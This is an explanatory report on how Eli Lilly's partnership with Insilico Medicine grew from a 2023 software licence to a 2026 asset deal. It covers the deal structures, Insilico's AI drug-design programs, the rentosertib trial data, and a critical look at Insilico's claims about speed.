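# How the Eli Lilly–Insilico Medicine partnership grew from 2023 to 2026

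## The two companies and the three kinds of contract between them

Eli Lilly, a US drug maker, and Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence (AI), made three agreements between 2023 and March 2026. First, in 2023, Lilly licensed Insilico's software. The companies did not disclose that deal at the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly continues AI push, inking $100M-plus research pact with Insilico*, and Insilico gave no price when it later announced the wider partnership. A research collaboration followed on 10 November 2025 and could bring Insilico over $100 million, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico and Lilly enter a research and licensing collaboration* (2025). Lilly also bought 1,617,500 shares at HK$24.05 each in Insilico's public offering, according to the company's allotment results. It paid about HK$38.9 million (US$5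 million) for 0.29% of Insilico, whose shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025. In the largest agreement, on 29 March 2026, Lilly obtained an exclusive worldwide licence to some of Insilico's early drug candidates, along with further joint research, for $115 million upfront and up to about $2.75 billion in total (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, described the sequence as a move "from tools to collaboration to assets" in an interview for *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*. Each stage used a different kind of contract.

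### Eli Lilly

Lilly is headquartered in Indianapolis and employs about 50,000 people. Its main products, as Morningstar's *Eli Lilly and Co* lists them, include Verzenio and Jaypirca for cancer, Taltz and Olumiant for immune disorders, and a large group for diabetes, obesity and related conditions. The last group now dominates sales. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 39% to $24.4 billion, mainly because of Mounjaro and Zepbound, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). Both are brand names for tirzepatide, which Lilly sells for type 2 diabetes and obesity. Mounjaro alone brought in $10.7 billion, about 44% of the quarter's revenue, based on figures in 金融界's *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Lilly expects revenue of $91–92 billion for the full year.

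A company that earns so much from one molecule has reason to look for the next ones, since cheaper copies can take its sales once the patents run out. ChemDiv's *Lilly expands AI drug development with Insilico deal worth up to $2.75B* offers this as a motive for the Insilico deal, though it is a vendor's commentary. Andrew Adams, who heads molecule discovery at Lilly, gave a narrower explanation in the March 2026 announcement, saying the collaboration would let Lilly explore new mechanisms and find promising candidates faster.

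Lilly buys a great deal of research from other companies. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $3.5 billion on research and development and agreed to acquire four companies, Orna, Centessa, Kelonia and Ajax, according to ChemXplore's *Eli Lilly Q1 2026* (2026). In the third quarter it took a $4.18 billion charge for unfinished research acquired with two more companies, AtaiBeckley and Curevo. The Insilico deals are small by comparison. The $115 million upfront payment equals less than half a day's revenue at Lilly's third-quarter rate of about $265 million a day. Lilly also has AI projects that don't involve Insilico. In October 2025 it teamed up with the chip maker Nvidia to build a supercomputer for drug research, and its TuneLab platform lets small biotechnology companies use some of Lilly's models in return for training data.

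### Insilico Medicine

Zhavoronkov founded Insilico in 2014. His starting idea, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech* (2026), was to use AI to analyse how compounds might affect cells, as an alternative to animal testing. The company now both discovers and develops drugs. News outlets variously place it in Massachusetts and Hong Kong. It issued the November 2025 announcement from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its principal Hong Kong office is at the city's Science Park. Its registered office is in the Cayman Islands. China Daily (2025) reported extensive operations in the United States and mainland China, and others in Canada and the Middle East.

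Insilico Medicine had 333 employees and consultants at the end of June 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). By August it had used its AI platform, Pharma.AI, to help produce 33 preclinical candidates, which are molecules ready for the safety studies that precede human trials. It sells no medicine of its own and earns its income from three activities: software subscriptions, discovery work for other companies, and licences to drug candidates it designed itself. The accounts combine the last two in one line. The figures below, in millions of US dollars, come from the interim results and from the company's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus of May 2025.

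| Revenue | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery and pipeline development | 28.6 | 47.8 | 79.7 | 103.1 |
| Software | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Work outside pharmaceuticals | – | – | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30.1 | 51.2 | 85.8 | 106.3 |

Lilly first became a customer through Insilico's software business, which has never brought in more than about 7% of Insilico's revenue in these periods. Insilico earns far more from the molecules. Its income is also uneven. It attributes the jump in 2026 mainly to upfront payments and cautions investors that it has no clear view of future revenue. Lilly takes in more revenue in half a day than Insilico did in all of 2024.

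### From a target to an approved drug

The March 2026 licence covers oral drugs. Most oral drugs are small molecules, which chemists can synthesize and which are usually small enough to pass from the gut into the blood. Developing one starts with a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on to change a disease. Researchers have to show that the target contributes to the disease and that a drug can bind to it. They then screen compounds against the target, and a compound with measurable activity is called a hit.

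A hit is rarely suitable as a medicine. It may bind too weakly, act on other proteins, or break down before it reaches the right tissue. Chemists alter its structure and test the new versions until they have a lead, a compound with better potency, selectivity and behaviour in the body. They then repeat this work, also considering safety and ease of manufacture, until they choose one optimized molecule, the preclinical candidate (PCC).

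The candidate then goes through the laboratory and animal studies that a regulator requires before human trials. The developer submits the results in an investigational new drug application (IND), the request to begin those trials. Phase I tests safety and dosage, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II tests the drug in a limited number of patients for side effects and early signs that it works. Phase III enrols enough patients, usually at many sites, to measure benefit and risk statistically. If the results are good enough, the developer applies for approval to sell the drug.

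Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After Phase I trials in New Zealand and China, Insilico ran a Phase IIa trial in China. Patients on the 60 mg daily dose gained an average of 98.4 mL in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath, while patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL. The result is encouraging, but a Phase IIa trial is too small to settle whether a drug works. Insilico started a Phase III trial in China in July 2026.

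The drugs that Lilly licensed in March 2026 were all still preclinical, so none had entered human trials. This matters for judging what AI contributes, because Insilico's reported average of 12 to 18 months covers only the time from discovering a target to confirming a preclinical candidate, before human trials begin.

### Three contracts, four questions

A drug maker can buy into this process at different points, and the type of contract depends on which point it chooses. Under a software licence, the drug maker pays to run the supplier's programs on its own projects. Under a research collaboration, the supplier does discovery work for the drug maker on agreed targets. An asset licence gives the drug maker rights to develop and sell particular drug candidates. Individual contracts vary, but the three types usually differ on four questions.

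| | Software licence | Research collaboration | Asset licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | The customer | Usually the partner, within agreed limits | The supplier, before the deal |
| Who designs the molecule? | The customer's scientists, using the programs | Mainly the supplier | The supplier, who has already done so |
| Who owns it? | Normally the customer | Depends on the contract; the partner commonly gets the rights to develop and sell it | The supplier often keeps the patents; the buyer holds the rights in the licence |
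| Who bears the cost of failure? | The customer | Usually the partner for trials; the supplier loses later payments | Mostly the buyer; the supplier loses later payments |

Insilico's software contracts are cheap by industry standards. In its 2025 application, Insilico Medicine listed a maximum one-year fee of $200,000 for programs it hosts and $525,000 for programs installed on a customer's private cloud. The fee does not depend on whether the customer finds a drug. These are standard prices, and Lilly may have paid a different amount.

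Research collaborations leave more to negotiate, starting with the choice of targets. In 2022 the French drug maker Sanofi signed up for work on up to six targets. Sanofi did not want to reveal targets it was only considering, so Insilico gave up the right to approve each one. In return, Insilico could keep a list of targets off limits, including those in its own pipeline. Insilico does research under an agreed plan, while Sanofi decides which compounds to take forward and controls the clinical trials and sales. In Insilico's agreement with the Chinese group Fosun, Fosun selects targets and Insilico approves them. Once a program has a preclinical candidate, Fosun can pay $1.5 million to take over the program, which lets Fosun look at the molecule before committing to the next stage. For one cancer drug, the two companies agreed to split equally the research costs through Phase I and all profits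 and losses.

An asset licence starts from a molecule that already exists. In September 2023 the US cancer company Exelixis licensed ISM3091, an Insilico cancer drug that had entered Phase I the month before. Exelixis obtained exclusive worldwide rights to develop, manufacture, sell and sublicense it. Exclusivity normally shuts out the owner too, so a buyer with no duty to develop the drug could leave it unused. Exelixis therefore had to promise "commercially reasonable efforts" to win approval and sell a product in the United States, in Britain or a major EU market, and in Japan or China.

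Lilly's March 2026 agreement combines an asset licence for existing candidates with a research collaboration on targets that Lilly selects.

### How the payments add up

Collaborations and asset licences usually have the same payment structure. The upfront payment is due for entering the agreement, whether or not a drug succeeds. Milestone payments are due only if a program reaches a stated development, regulatory or sales goal. Tiered royalties are a percentage of sales that changes as sales rise. Total deal value is the upfront payment plus all possible milestone payments, so it is a maximum, not a forecast.

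Take an invented case. A small company licenses a preclinical candidate to a large one for $10 million upfront. The buyer owes another $5 million when the first volunteer takes the drug, $15 million when Phase III starts and $20 million on approval. It owes $50 million when annual sales first pass $500 million, and $100 million when they first pass $1 billion. It also pays a royalty of 5% on the first $500 million of each year's sales and 10% on anything above that. The companies can announce a deal worth up to $200 million:

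$10m + ($5m + $15m + $20m) + ($50m + $100m) = $200m

If the drug fails in Phase II, the small company has received $15 million, or 7.5% of the announced total, and the buyer has also lost whatever it spent on the trials. If the drug instead wins approval and sales peak at $800 million a year, the small company collects $100 million in upfront and milestone payments, half the announced total. It also earns royalties, which the total excludes. In the peak year these come to $55 million ($25 million on the first $500 million of sales and $30 million on the rest). A successful drug can therefore earn the small company more than the announced total, but most kinds of failure leave it with a small fraction of that amount.

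Insilico's real contracts are structured the same way. Exelixis paid $80 million upfront and could owe another $100 million in development milestones and $775 million in commercial ones, for a total of $955 million. More than four-fifths of that total depends on sales of a drug that had barely begun human testing. By November 2024, Insilico had received the upfront payment and one $10 million milestone. The Sanofi contract would pay a maximum of about $1.2 billion if Sanofi names all six targets and every program succeeds. Insilico recorded a total of $12.5 million in revenue from it in 2022 and 2023, equal to the initial upfront payment.

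Companies also differ in what they include in a headline figure. Insilico included royalties in the "over $100 million" of November 2025 but excluded them from the $2.75 billion of March 2026, so the two sums are not strictly comparable. Insilico puts the combined contract value of all its significant deals since 2021 at about $11 billion, roughly a hundred times its revenue for the first half of 2026. Part of that gap exists because deals worth about $7.3 billion date from 2026, and few of their milestones could have come due yet. The rest depends on drugs that have not yet been proven in patients.

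## What Pharma.AI does, from disease data to a drug candidate

When Lilly became a customer in 2023, Insilico's Pharma.AI platform had three main programs. PandaOmics ranks possible targets for a disease, Chemistry42 designs small molecules to act on a chosen target, and inClinico estimates whether a drug will get past Phase II. Insilico now groups its programs as Biology42, Chemistry42, Medicine42 and Science42, and in 2026 it added agent-based tools. Customers can use one program without the others, so a drug maker that already has a target can start with Chemistry42.

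### PandaOmics: ranking the targets

A disease can change the activity of thousands of genes, and many of those changes are effects of the illness, not causes. PandaOmics narrows the list to genes whose proteins might make good drug targets. Its main input is "omics" data, meaning large-scale measurements of gene activity, proteins or chemical marks on DNA, usually from both diseased and healthy tissue. It also uses genetic studies, which link mutations and inherited variants to diseases, and text from scientific papers, patents, grant applications and clinical trial records. *Hallmarks of aging-based dual-purpose disease and age-associated targets predicted using PandaOmics*, a paper by Insilico and its collaborators, puts the collection at about 1.9 trillion data points from over 10 million samples, plus more than 40 million documents. Customers can also upload their own data, which other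 users can't see.

The program scores each gene with 23 models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Thirteen of them use omics data and ten use text, grant funding or the standing of researchers, going by the list in *Lysosomal cystine export regulates mTORC1 signaling to guide kidney epithelial cell fate*, a study of a rare kidney disease. The models vary a lot:

- Expression compares the gene's activity in diseased and healthy tissue.
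- Network Neighbors uses a map of which proteins interact. A gene scores higher if many of its neighbours on the map show changed activity in the disease.
- Causal inference works back from the genes that changed to the regulators that could have changed them.
- Heterogeneous graph walk follows random paths through a network that mixes different kinds of item, such as genes and diseases. Genes that the paths often reach from the disease score higher.
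- Attention counts how often the texts mention the gene.
- Average Hirsch is the mean h-index, a measure of citations, of the scientists who publish on the gene and the disease.

PandaOmics then combines the scores into one ranking. In *AI-Driven Drug Target Screening Platform Identified Oncogene CACNA2D1 Activated by Enhancer Infestation*, a study of an upper-throat cancer, all 23 models had equal weight. According to Insilico Medicine's *Prioritization Scores*, the 2026 version starts with five core scores, and users can turn on others or set their own weights.

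The settings can change which gene comes first. In an invented example, two genes are ranked by the simple average of three scores. Gene A, which few scientists have studied, scores 0.9 for expression, 0.8 for network neighbours and 0.1 for attention, an average of 0.6. Gene B, which is well known, scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.7, so it ranks first. If the user switches off the attention score, gene A ranks first, with 0.85 to gene B's 0.6. A drug maker that wants a well-supported target can therefore get a different list from one that wants a target its rivals have missed, even if both use the same data. Users can also filter the list by protein family, by tissue, by how far other companies' drugs have progressed, and by whether a small molecule is likely to reach the protein.

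Insilico checked the rankings with what it calls a "time machine" test. It trained the models on data published before a certain date, then looked at whether they had picked out the targets that drug companies later pursued. This guards against hindsight, but it measures how well the models predict the industry's interest, and companies often pursue targets that turn out to be wrong. Researchers still have to test a highly ranked target in the laboratory.

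### Chemistry42: designing the molecule

Chemistry42 is used once there is a target. Insilico launched it in 2020, and Ivanenkov, Polykovskiy and colleagues (2023), all Insilico employees, described how it works in their paper *Chemistry42*. By then, more than 20 pharmaceutical companies had used it.

A chemist starts by giving the program either a three-dimensional structure of the target protein or a molecule that already binds to it. With a protein structure, the chemist also picks the pocket that the new molecule should fit, or accepts one that the software suggests. The chemist can also specify a pharmacophore, a pattern of features the molecule should have in space, such as a hydrogen bond at a particular spot. The chemist then sets acceptable ranges for properties such as size. To improve an existing hit, the chemist can hold part of the molecule fixed and let the program vary the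 rest.

More than 40 generative models then propose structures in parallel. Some are language models that write a molecule as a string of characters, much as a chatbot writes words. Evolutionary algorithms alter and recombine structures over many rounds and keep the best ones. Autoencoders convert known molecules into lists of numbers, then decode slightly different numbers into new molecules. Insilico runs the models together because they have different strengths. For example, some search widely for new kinds of structure, while others refine structures already found.

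The program scores each structure as it appears. It first runs checks that need only the flat chemical diagram, then slower ones that need the molecule's shape.

| Check | What it measures | How |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry filters | Reactive, unstable or potentially toxic groups | More than 460 in-house rules |
| Drug-likeness | Whether the molecule resembles known oral drugs | Lipinski's rule of five (limits on weight, fattiness and hydrogen-bonding groups), plus further ranges |
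| Synthetic accessibility | Whether chemists could make it | Splits the molecule into parts and compares them with about 200,000 common building blocks |
| Novelty and diversity | Difference from known molecules and from the other proposals | Similarity scores |
| Target class | Resemblance to molecules that act on the same family of proteins | A map built from over 800,000 tested molecules |
| Pharmacophore and shape | Fit to the required pattern or to a reference molecule | Comparison of the molecule's possible 3D forms |
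| Pocket fit | Estimated strength of binding | An energy score in kcal/mol; more negative is better |

These aims often conflict. A molecule that fills the pocket well may dissolve poorly or take too many steps to make. The chemist therefore sets how much each check counts (its weight) and how strict it is (its threshold). The scores go back to the generative models as a reward, and the models shift towards the kinds of structure that scored well. This training method is called reinforcement learning. The cycle usually settles after about 72 hours and leaves a ranked list.

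Ivanenkov and colleagues estimate that a user of average skill gets one to five molecules worth making from a first run, while an expert gets ten to twenty. So the same licence can be worth much more to a company with good computational chemists, which Lilly presumably has. The scores are only predictions. If the binding score is too high for some type of molecule, the feedback will steer the models towards that type, and chemists will discover the error only when they make and test the molecules.

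### The GENTRL study and a harder test

Chemistry42 grew out of GENTRL, an earlier Insilico program that became widely known through a 2019 study. GENTRL was a single generative model, an autoencoder with reinforcement learning. Insilico used it to design inhibitors of DDR1, a kinase involved in fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, often switching proteins on or off. The team trained the model on a large library of drug-like compounds, then on known kinase inhibitors, including inhibitors of DDR1. They based the reward for reinforcement learning on three maps of chemical similarity.

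GENTRL's generation phase took 21 days and produced 30,000 structures. After filters removed the unsuitable ones, the team picked 40 of the rest at random, and chemists chose six based on how easy they would be to make. By day 35 the team had made all six and tested them on the enzyme. Potency is usually measured by the IC50, the concentration that cuts the enzyme's activity by half, so a lower figure is better. The two best compounds were potent, with IC50s of 10 and 21 nanomolar (nM), and two others had no effect on it. Ivanenkov and colleagues write that more than half of the six had IC50s below 1,000 nM, whereas *MolFilterGAN*, an outside study of ways to sort AI-designed molecules, counts three. The team also tested one compound in mice, where it behaved well in the body. The whole project took 46 days.

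Critics objected that GENTRL's designs weren't different enough from the active molecules in its training data, according to *Autonomous molecule generation using reinforcement learning and docking*. Insilico had built in a preference for structures unlike those in papers and patents, and nobody had published or patented the six compounds before, as *In silico Methods for Design of Kinase Inhibitors as Anticancer Drugs* notes. Both can be true, because a molecule can be new enough to patent and still closely resemble a known drug. In that case, the model has shown that it can vary a good design, but not that it can find one. *Autonomous molecule generation* adds that this approach needs plenty of test data on the target, which a new target usually lacks.

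Choosing which molecules to make also took a lot of work outside the generative model. *MolFilterGAN* later ranked the same 30,000 structures using a standard simulation of binding, and none of the three active compounds made the top six. Two of them did when the paper's own filter was added to the simulation.

A later Insilico project dealt with the shortage of data more directly. Its target was CDK20, a kinase that PandaOmics had picked out for liver cancer. Nobody had determined CDK20's structure by experiment, so the team used one predicted by AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program. Chemistry42 designed 8,918 molecules, from which the team shortlisted 54 and made seven. One of them bound to CDK20, but weakly, with a dissociation constant (Kd) of about 9,000 nM. Kd is the concentration at which half of the protein has a molecule attached, so again lower is better. The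 team found this hit in 30 days, according to *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, but it barely affected the enzyme's activity. In a second round, the team made six more molecules based on the hit, and two of them had Kds of 210 and 375 nM.

The DDR1 and CDK20 results aren't directly comparable, because IC50 and Kd measure different things, but the gap between them is wide. The first batch for DDR1, a target with good data, included a compound potent at 10 nM. CDK20 had very little data, and its first batch gave a weak starting point that the team then had to improve, as chemists have to do with most hits.

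### inClinico: forecasting the trial

Many drugs that look good in animals and in Phase I fail in Phase II. inClinico estimates the probability that a drug will move from Phase II to Phase III. It combines omics data on the target and the properties of the molecule with the design of the trial: how the sponsor assigns patients, who can join, what the trial measures and where it takes place. Insilico Medicine also offers a breakdown of which trial details most affected the forecast, and a sponsor could in principle use this to change the trial plan.

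Insilico trained inClinico on more than 55,600 Phase II trials, according to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, an outside review, reports that all of them began before 2018. The program's reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.88. Given one trial that led to Phase III and one that didn't, a program with that score gives the higher probability to the one that did 88% of the time, which is different from getting 88% of its forecasts right. Guessing would score 0.5.

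Another model, which predicts drug approvals, reached 0.78 to 0.81, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. These figures don't show which program is better, because approval is a different outcome. Over seven years, Insilico also publicly posted dated predictions for several Phase II trials before the results came in. Borfitz (2023), in *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem*, reported that the program had predicted the outcomes successfully. This is better evidence than a test on old data, but several trials is a small sample. Moving to Phase III is also an imperfect sign that a drug works, because companies sometimes drop a promising drug to save money or continue with a doubtful one.

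### Rentosertib: from a ranked list to a molecule

Insilico has published more about rentosertib than about most of its drugs, from the choice of target to the first results in patients. Rentosertib targets the kinase TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung disease. Half of IPF patients die within roughly two to four years of diagnosis.

In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) began with omics data from the tissue of IPF patients. They ran PandaOmics with a preset for kinases and filters for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule can reach. TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates, scoring well on measures that included expression, network neighbours, causal inference and the graph walk. Scientists had already tied TNIK to several of the signalling pathways that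 drive fibrosis, but had not studied it as a treatment target in IPF. The software connected TNIK to IPF as a potential target, after people had chosen to look for a little-studied kinase.

The team then looked for supporting evidence in a separate dataset that measures gene activity cell by cell. In several cell types, including the myofibroblasts that lay down scar tissue, TNIK was more active in fibrotic lungs than in healthy ones.

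Designing the drug was easier than it had been for CDK20, because other researchers had already published structures of TNIK with inhibitors attached. The team gave Chemistry42 one of these structures and chose the pocket where TNIK normally holds ATP, the molecule it takes phosphate from. Many kinase drugs bind in this pocket, but it is similar across many kinases, so they can bind to the wrong ones. The team therefore asked for molecules that would form a hydrogen bond at a particular point in the pocket and extend a greasy group into a cavity behind it, which varies more between kinases.

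The first rounds gave compounds that bound TNIK at nanomolar concentrations but would have made poor medicines. Liver extracts broke them down quickly, they dissolved poorly, and they blocked liver enzymes that clear other drugs from the body. The team then fixed these faults, producing rentosertib, which binds TNIK with a Kd of 4.3 nM and halves its activity at 31 nM. In a broad panel of kinases, rentosertib blocked TNIK most strongly, but it also blocked several others at concentrations below 1,000 nM, including DDR1. Ren and colleagues point out that most of these also promote fibrosis, so blocking them could help patients. It also makes it harder to tell how much of any benefit comes from blocking TNIK, and so how good the AI's choice of target was.

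Rentosertib reduced fibrosis in mice and rats. In the first Phase I trial, 78 healthy volunteers tolerated it well, and a separate trial in China gave similar results.

### Rentosertib in patients

The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 people with IPF at 22 sites in China. Investigators randomly assigned them to placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which treatment. Patients could keep taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the standard drugs for IPF. The trial mainly tested safety. The figures in the table come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* and count every medical problem during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.

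| Group | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The most common problems were low potassium, diarrhoea and signs of liver trouble. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were also the main side effects that led patients to stop treatment. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes adverse event rates as similar across the groups. That is fair for adverse events overall, but serious events affected 39% of patients on the top dose and 18% of those on placebo. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to watch the liver results in the larger trial.

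Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The rise is encouraging because IPF patients normally lose capacity over time, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges gives a difference of about 119 mL between the groups, with an interval from about −10 to 250 mL. So the drug may have a large benefit, but the trial can't quite rule out that it has none. Quality-of-life scores were largely inconclusive, although patients on the top dose reported less trouble with coughing.

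Xu Zuojun's team at Peking Union Medical College Hospital led the trial, and the hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) reports "favorable safety and efficacy profiles" for the drug. A 12-week trial with 18 patients per dose is too short and too small to support the efficacy claim.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who had no part in the trial, told Saintsing about a more specific problem in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. Rentosertib gave no additional benefit to patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Both drugs will soon get cheaper as their patents expire, and Cruwys thinks a new drug that adds no benefit to them would struggle to sell. He wanted the lack of added benefit explained before any larger trial. He was cautiously optimistic about TNIK as a target, but noted that Insilico had used much the same pathways, datasets and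 animal models as everyone else in the field, and that most drugs developed this way have failed in later trials. A third drug, nerandomilast, is now approved for IPF (*Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*), which adds to the competition.

Insilico went straight to Phase III in China anyway, skipping the usual Phase IIb trial, which would have tested the dose in more patients, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The Phase III trial will compare once-daily rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. It will have more than four times as many patients as Phase IIa and last more than four times as long, which should be enough to show whether an effect of the size seen so far is real. The company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028 and to have first results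 by December 2029, according to Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). If the results are good, approval could follow in September 2030. A separate US Phase IIa trial, planned for 60 patients, should show whether the early results hold outside China.

### How fast is it?

Insilico Medicine says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional early-stage discovery. If these timelines are accurate, it saves one to three years on each drug. The company also reports making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per program.

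Insilico is inconsistent about the starting point it uses when reporting how long it takes to reach a drug candidate. For rentosertib, Ren and colleagues count about 18 months from the discovery of the target to the choice of the candidate. Zhavoronkov has described the same 18 months as starting with the selection of the target, which could be later. In July 2026 he spoke of records of 9 to 18 months "from zero", and *AI Meets IPF*, a post by Insilico staff, gives an average of 13 months from the start of a project. A project that begins with a known target skips the search for one, so an average that includes both kinds of project will understate the time needed when the target must also be found. Insilico also sets the end point, because it decides when a molecule is good enough to nominate.

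Insilico measured all of this itself, and an average time to nomination leaves out any projects that never produced a candidate. The 2.5 to 4 years is a general industry range, not the record of other teams working on the same targets, and easy targets with plenty of data go faster by any method. The published dates for rentosertib still fit the claim, and a company with 31 preclinical candidates by July 2026 is clearly productive. But the figures can't show how much of the speed comes from the AI and how much from the choice of projects or the way Insilico runs its laboratories.

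Zhavoronkov told reporters in July 2026 that after the candidate stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Rentosertib finished its first human tests about 30 months after the search for a target began. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019. If the drug is approved on schedule in September 2030, it will have taken nearly 11 years, and the part that the AI shortened will make up about a seventh of that time.

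How much speed matters depends on how often the candidates fail. So far, AI-discovered drugs have generally failed in Phase II about as often as others, as Zhavoronkov and his co-authors acknowledged when they published the rentosertib results. By July 2026, 13 of Insilico's 31 candidates had clearance for human trials, and only rentosertib had reached Phase III.

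## 2023: Lilly licenses the software

Lilly and Insilico did not announce their first agreement. Insilico disclosed it briefly about two years later, on 10 November 2025, in the release about the research collaboration. Insilico wrote that the partnership "originated with the AI-based software licensing agreement in 2023", and Zhavoronkov called Lilly "a valued user of our Pharma.AI software suite".

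Lilly wanted the software to support its own discovery work, according to Labmate Online's *Insilico Medicine announces alliance with Eli Lilly to apply generative AI*. An article carried by HEAL Security dates the deal to late 2023. Neither company has disclosed the price, how long the licence ran or which programs it covered.

The best guide to the missing terms is Insilico's description of its software business in its applications to list in Hong Kong. It applied in March 2024, a few months after the Lilly deal, and again in May 2025.

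### How Insilico sells its software

In March 2024, Insilico Medicine sold three parts of Pharma.AI: Biology42, Chemistry42 and Medicine42. Most contained several programs. Chemistry42, for example, had separate tools to predict which kinases a molecule would affect, how the body would absorb it and break it down, and how tightly it would bind. A chemist could also skip the generative models and use the scoring tools on molecules designed by hand, which would suit a company like Lilly that already has many compounds.

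Insilico said at the time that it kept no component or function for internal use only, so a customer who paid for everything could run the same programs as its own scientists. The matching passage in the May 2025 application leaves that statement out. By then Insilico had also added Science42, its research and writing assistant, to the list.

Customers can use the programs as hosted software, which Insilico runs in the cloud and they access through a web browser, or as installed software, which they run on a computer or private cloud that they control. Insilico began offering installation in 2021. In March 2024 it still offered this only for Chemistry42, but by May 2025 it offered it for PandaOmics as well.

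In March 2024, the maximum annual fee was $150,000 for hosted software and $500,000 for installed software, including the one-off installation cost. Both limits had risen by May 2025. Within these limits, the price depends on the programs ordered, the number of accounts or sites, and whether the customer is a business or a non-profit such as a university.

A typical contract lasts one year at a fixed price, with no refunds. It doesn't renew automatically, so a customer who wants to continue signs a new agreement or places a new order. Either side can end the contract early if the other commits a serious breach or becomes insolvent. By comparison, Sanofi can leave its research collaboration with Insilico for any reason with 60 days' notice. A software customer needs that right less because it has committed to only one year's fee.

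On these standard terms, a licence signed in late 2023 would have run out in late 2024. A year after that, Zhavoronkov said Lilly "has been" a valued user, which suggests that Lilly renewed or signed for longer, although he could also have been describing a former customer. If Lilly did renew, the programs changed while it was using them. During 2025, Insilico added four scores to PandaOmics and launched Nach01, a model that works with both text and chemical structures, according to Insilico Medicine's *Annual Report 2025*.

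### Who owns the results, and who can see them

Insilico keeps all intellectual property "in or related to the subscription platform", but its summary of the standard terms doesn't mention the molecules that customers design. Its research contracts are much clearer about who owns the molecules. Insilico says that under its 2022 agreement with Sanofi, Sanofi owns the rights to the resulting molecules, and Insilico owns any general improvements to Pharma.AI, unless those improvements draw on Sanofi's earlier inventions.

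A software customer has an even stronger claim to its molecules than Sanofi does, because its own staff do all the work and Insilico takes no milestone payments or royalties. The customer probably owns what it designs, but Insilico has not published the ownership clause.

Whether Insilico can see a customer's work probably depends on how the customer uses the software. Targets and structures can stay on the customer's own systems if the program is installed there, but a hosted program puts them on a platform that Insilico runs. Other users can't see data that a customer uploads to PandaOmics, though Insilico's staff may still be able to. It is also unclear from the published summary whether Insilico may use customers' activity to improve its models.

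Drug makers care about this because a list of targets shows rivals what a company plans to work on. Sanofi would not tell even Insilico which targets it was considering. In early 2024, a customer could install Chemistry42 and design molecules privately, but it had to use the hosted version of PandaOmics to look for targets. Outside China, PandaOmics also had a chat function built on OpenAI's ChatGPT, so a careful customer would have asked where its questions were sent.

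### A common purchase

Lilly was one of many large drug companies to license Insilico's software. By Insilico's own count, 13 of the world's 20 largest had done so, a figure it later raised to 14. The count doesn't show how much each company used the software or whether any of them found a drug with it.

The software has brought in little money despite its many customers. Each average below is the year's software revenue divided by the number of subscription customers.

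| Year | Software revenue | Share of total revenue | Subscription customers | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.5m | 5.0% | 41 | $37,000 |
| 2023 | $3.4m | 6.6% | 50 | $67,000 |
| 2024 | $4.0m | 4.6% | 153 | $26,000 |

In 2024 the number of customers tripled, but software revenue rose by only 18%. Most of the new customers must have paid far less than the maximum fee, perhaps because many were universities or small companies, though Insilico doesn't break the figures down by type of customer. In 2023 it earned $39.0 million from Exelixis for the rights to one cancer drug, more than 11 times its software revenue that year.

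### A customer that is probably Lilly

One of Insilico's five largest customers in 2023 was "Customer A", a US drug company that accounted for $1.0 million of revenue from an "AI based software license". Insilico put Customer A's market value at $542 billion in the March 2024 application and $735 billion in the May 2025 one. No other US drug maker was worth nearly that much on either date, so Customer A is very probably Lilly, though neither application names it.

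The length of the relationship fits less well. For 2023, Insilico lists two years for Customer A. The same table lists one year for Exelixis, which signed in September 2023, and two for Sanofi's subsidiary Genzyme, which signed in October 2022. This suggests that Customer A was already dealing with Insilico in 2022, but Insilico dates its partnership with Lilly from 2023. A trial or a small order before the main licence could explain the difference.

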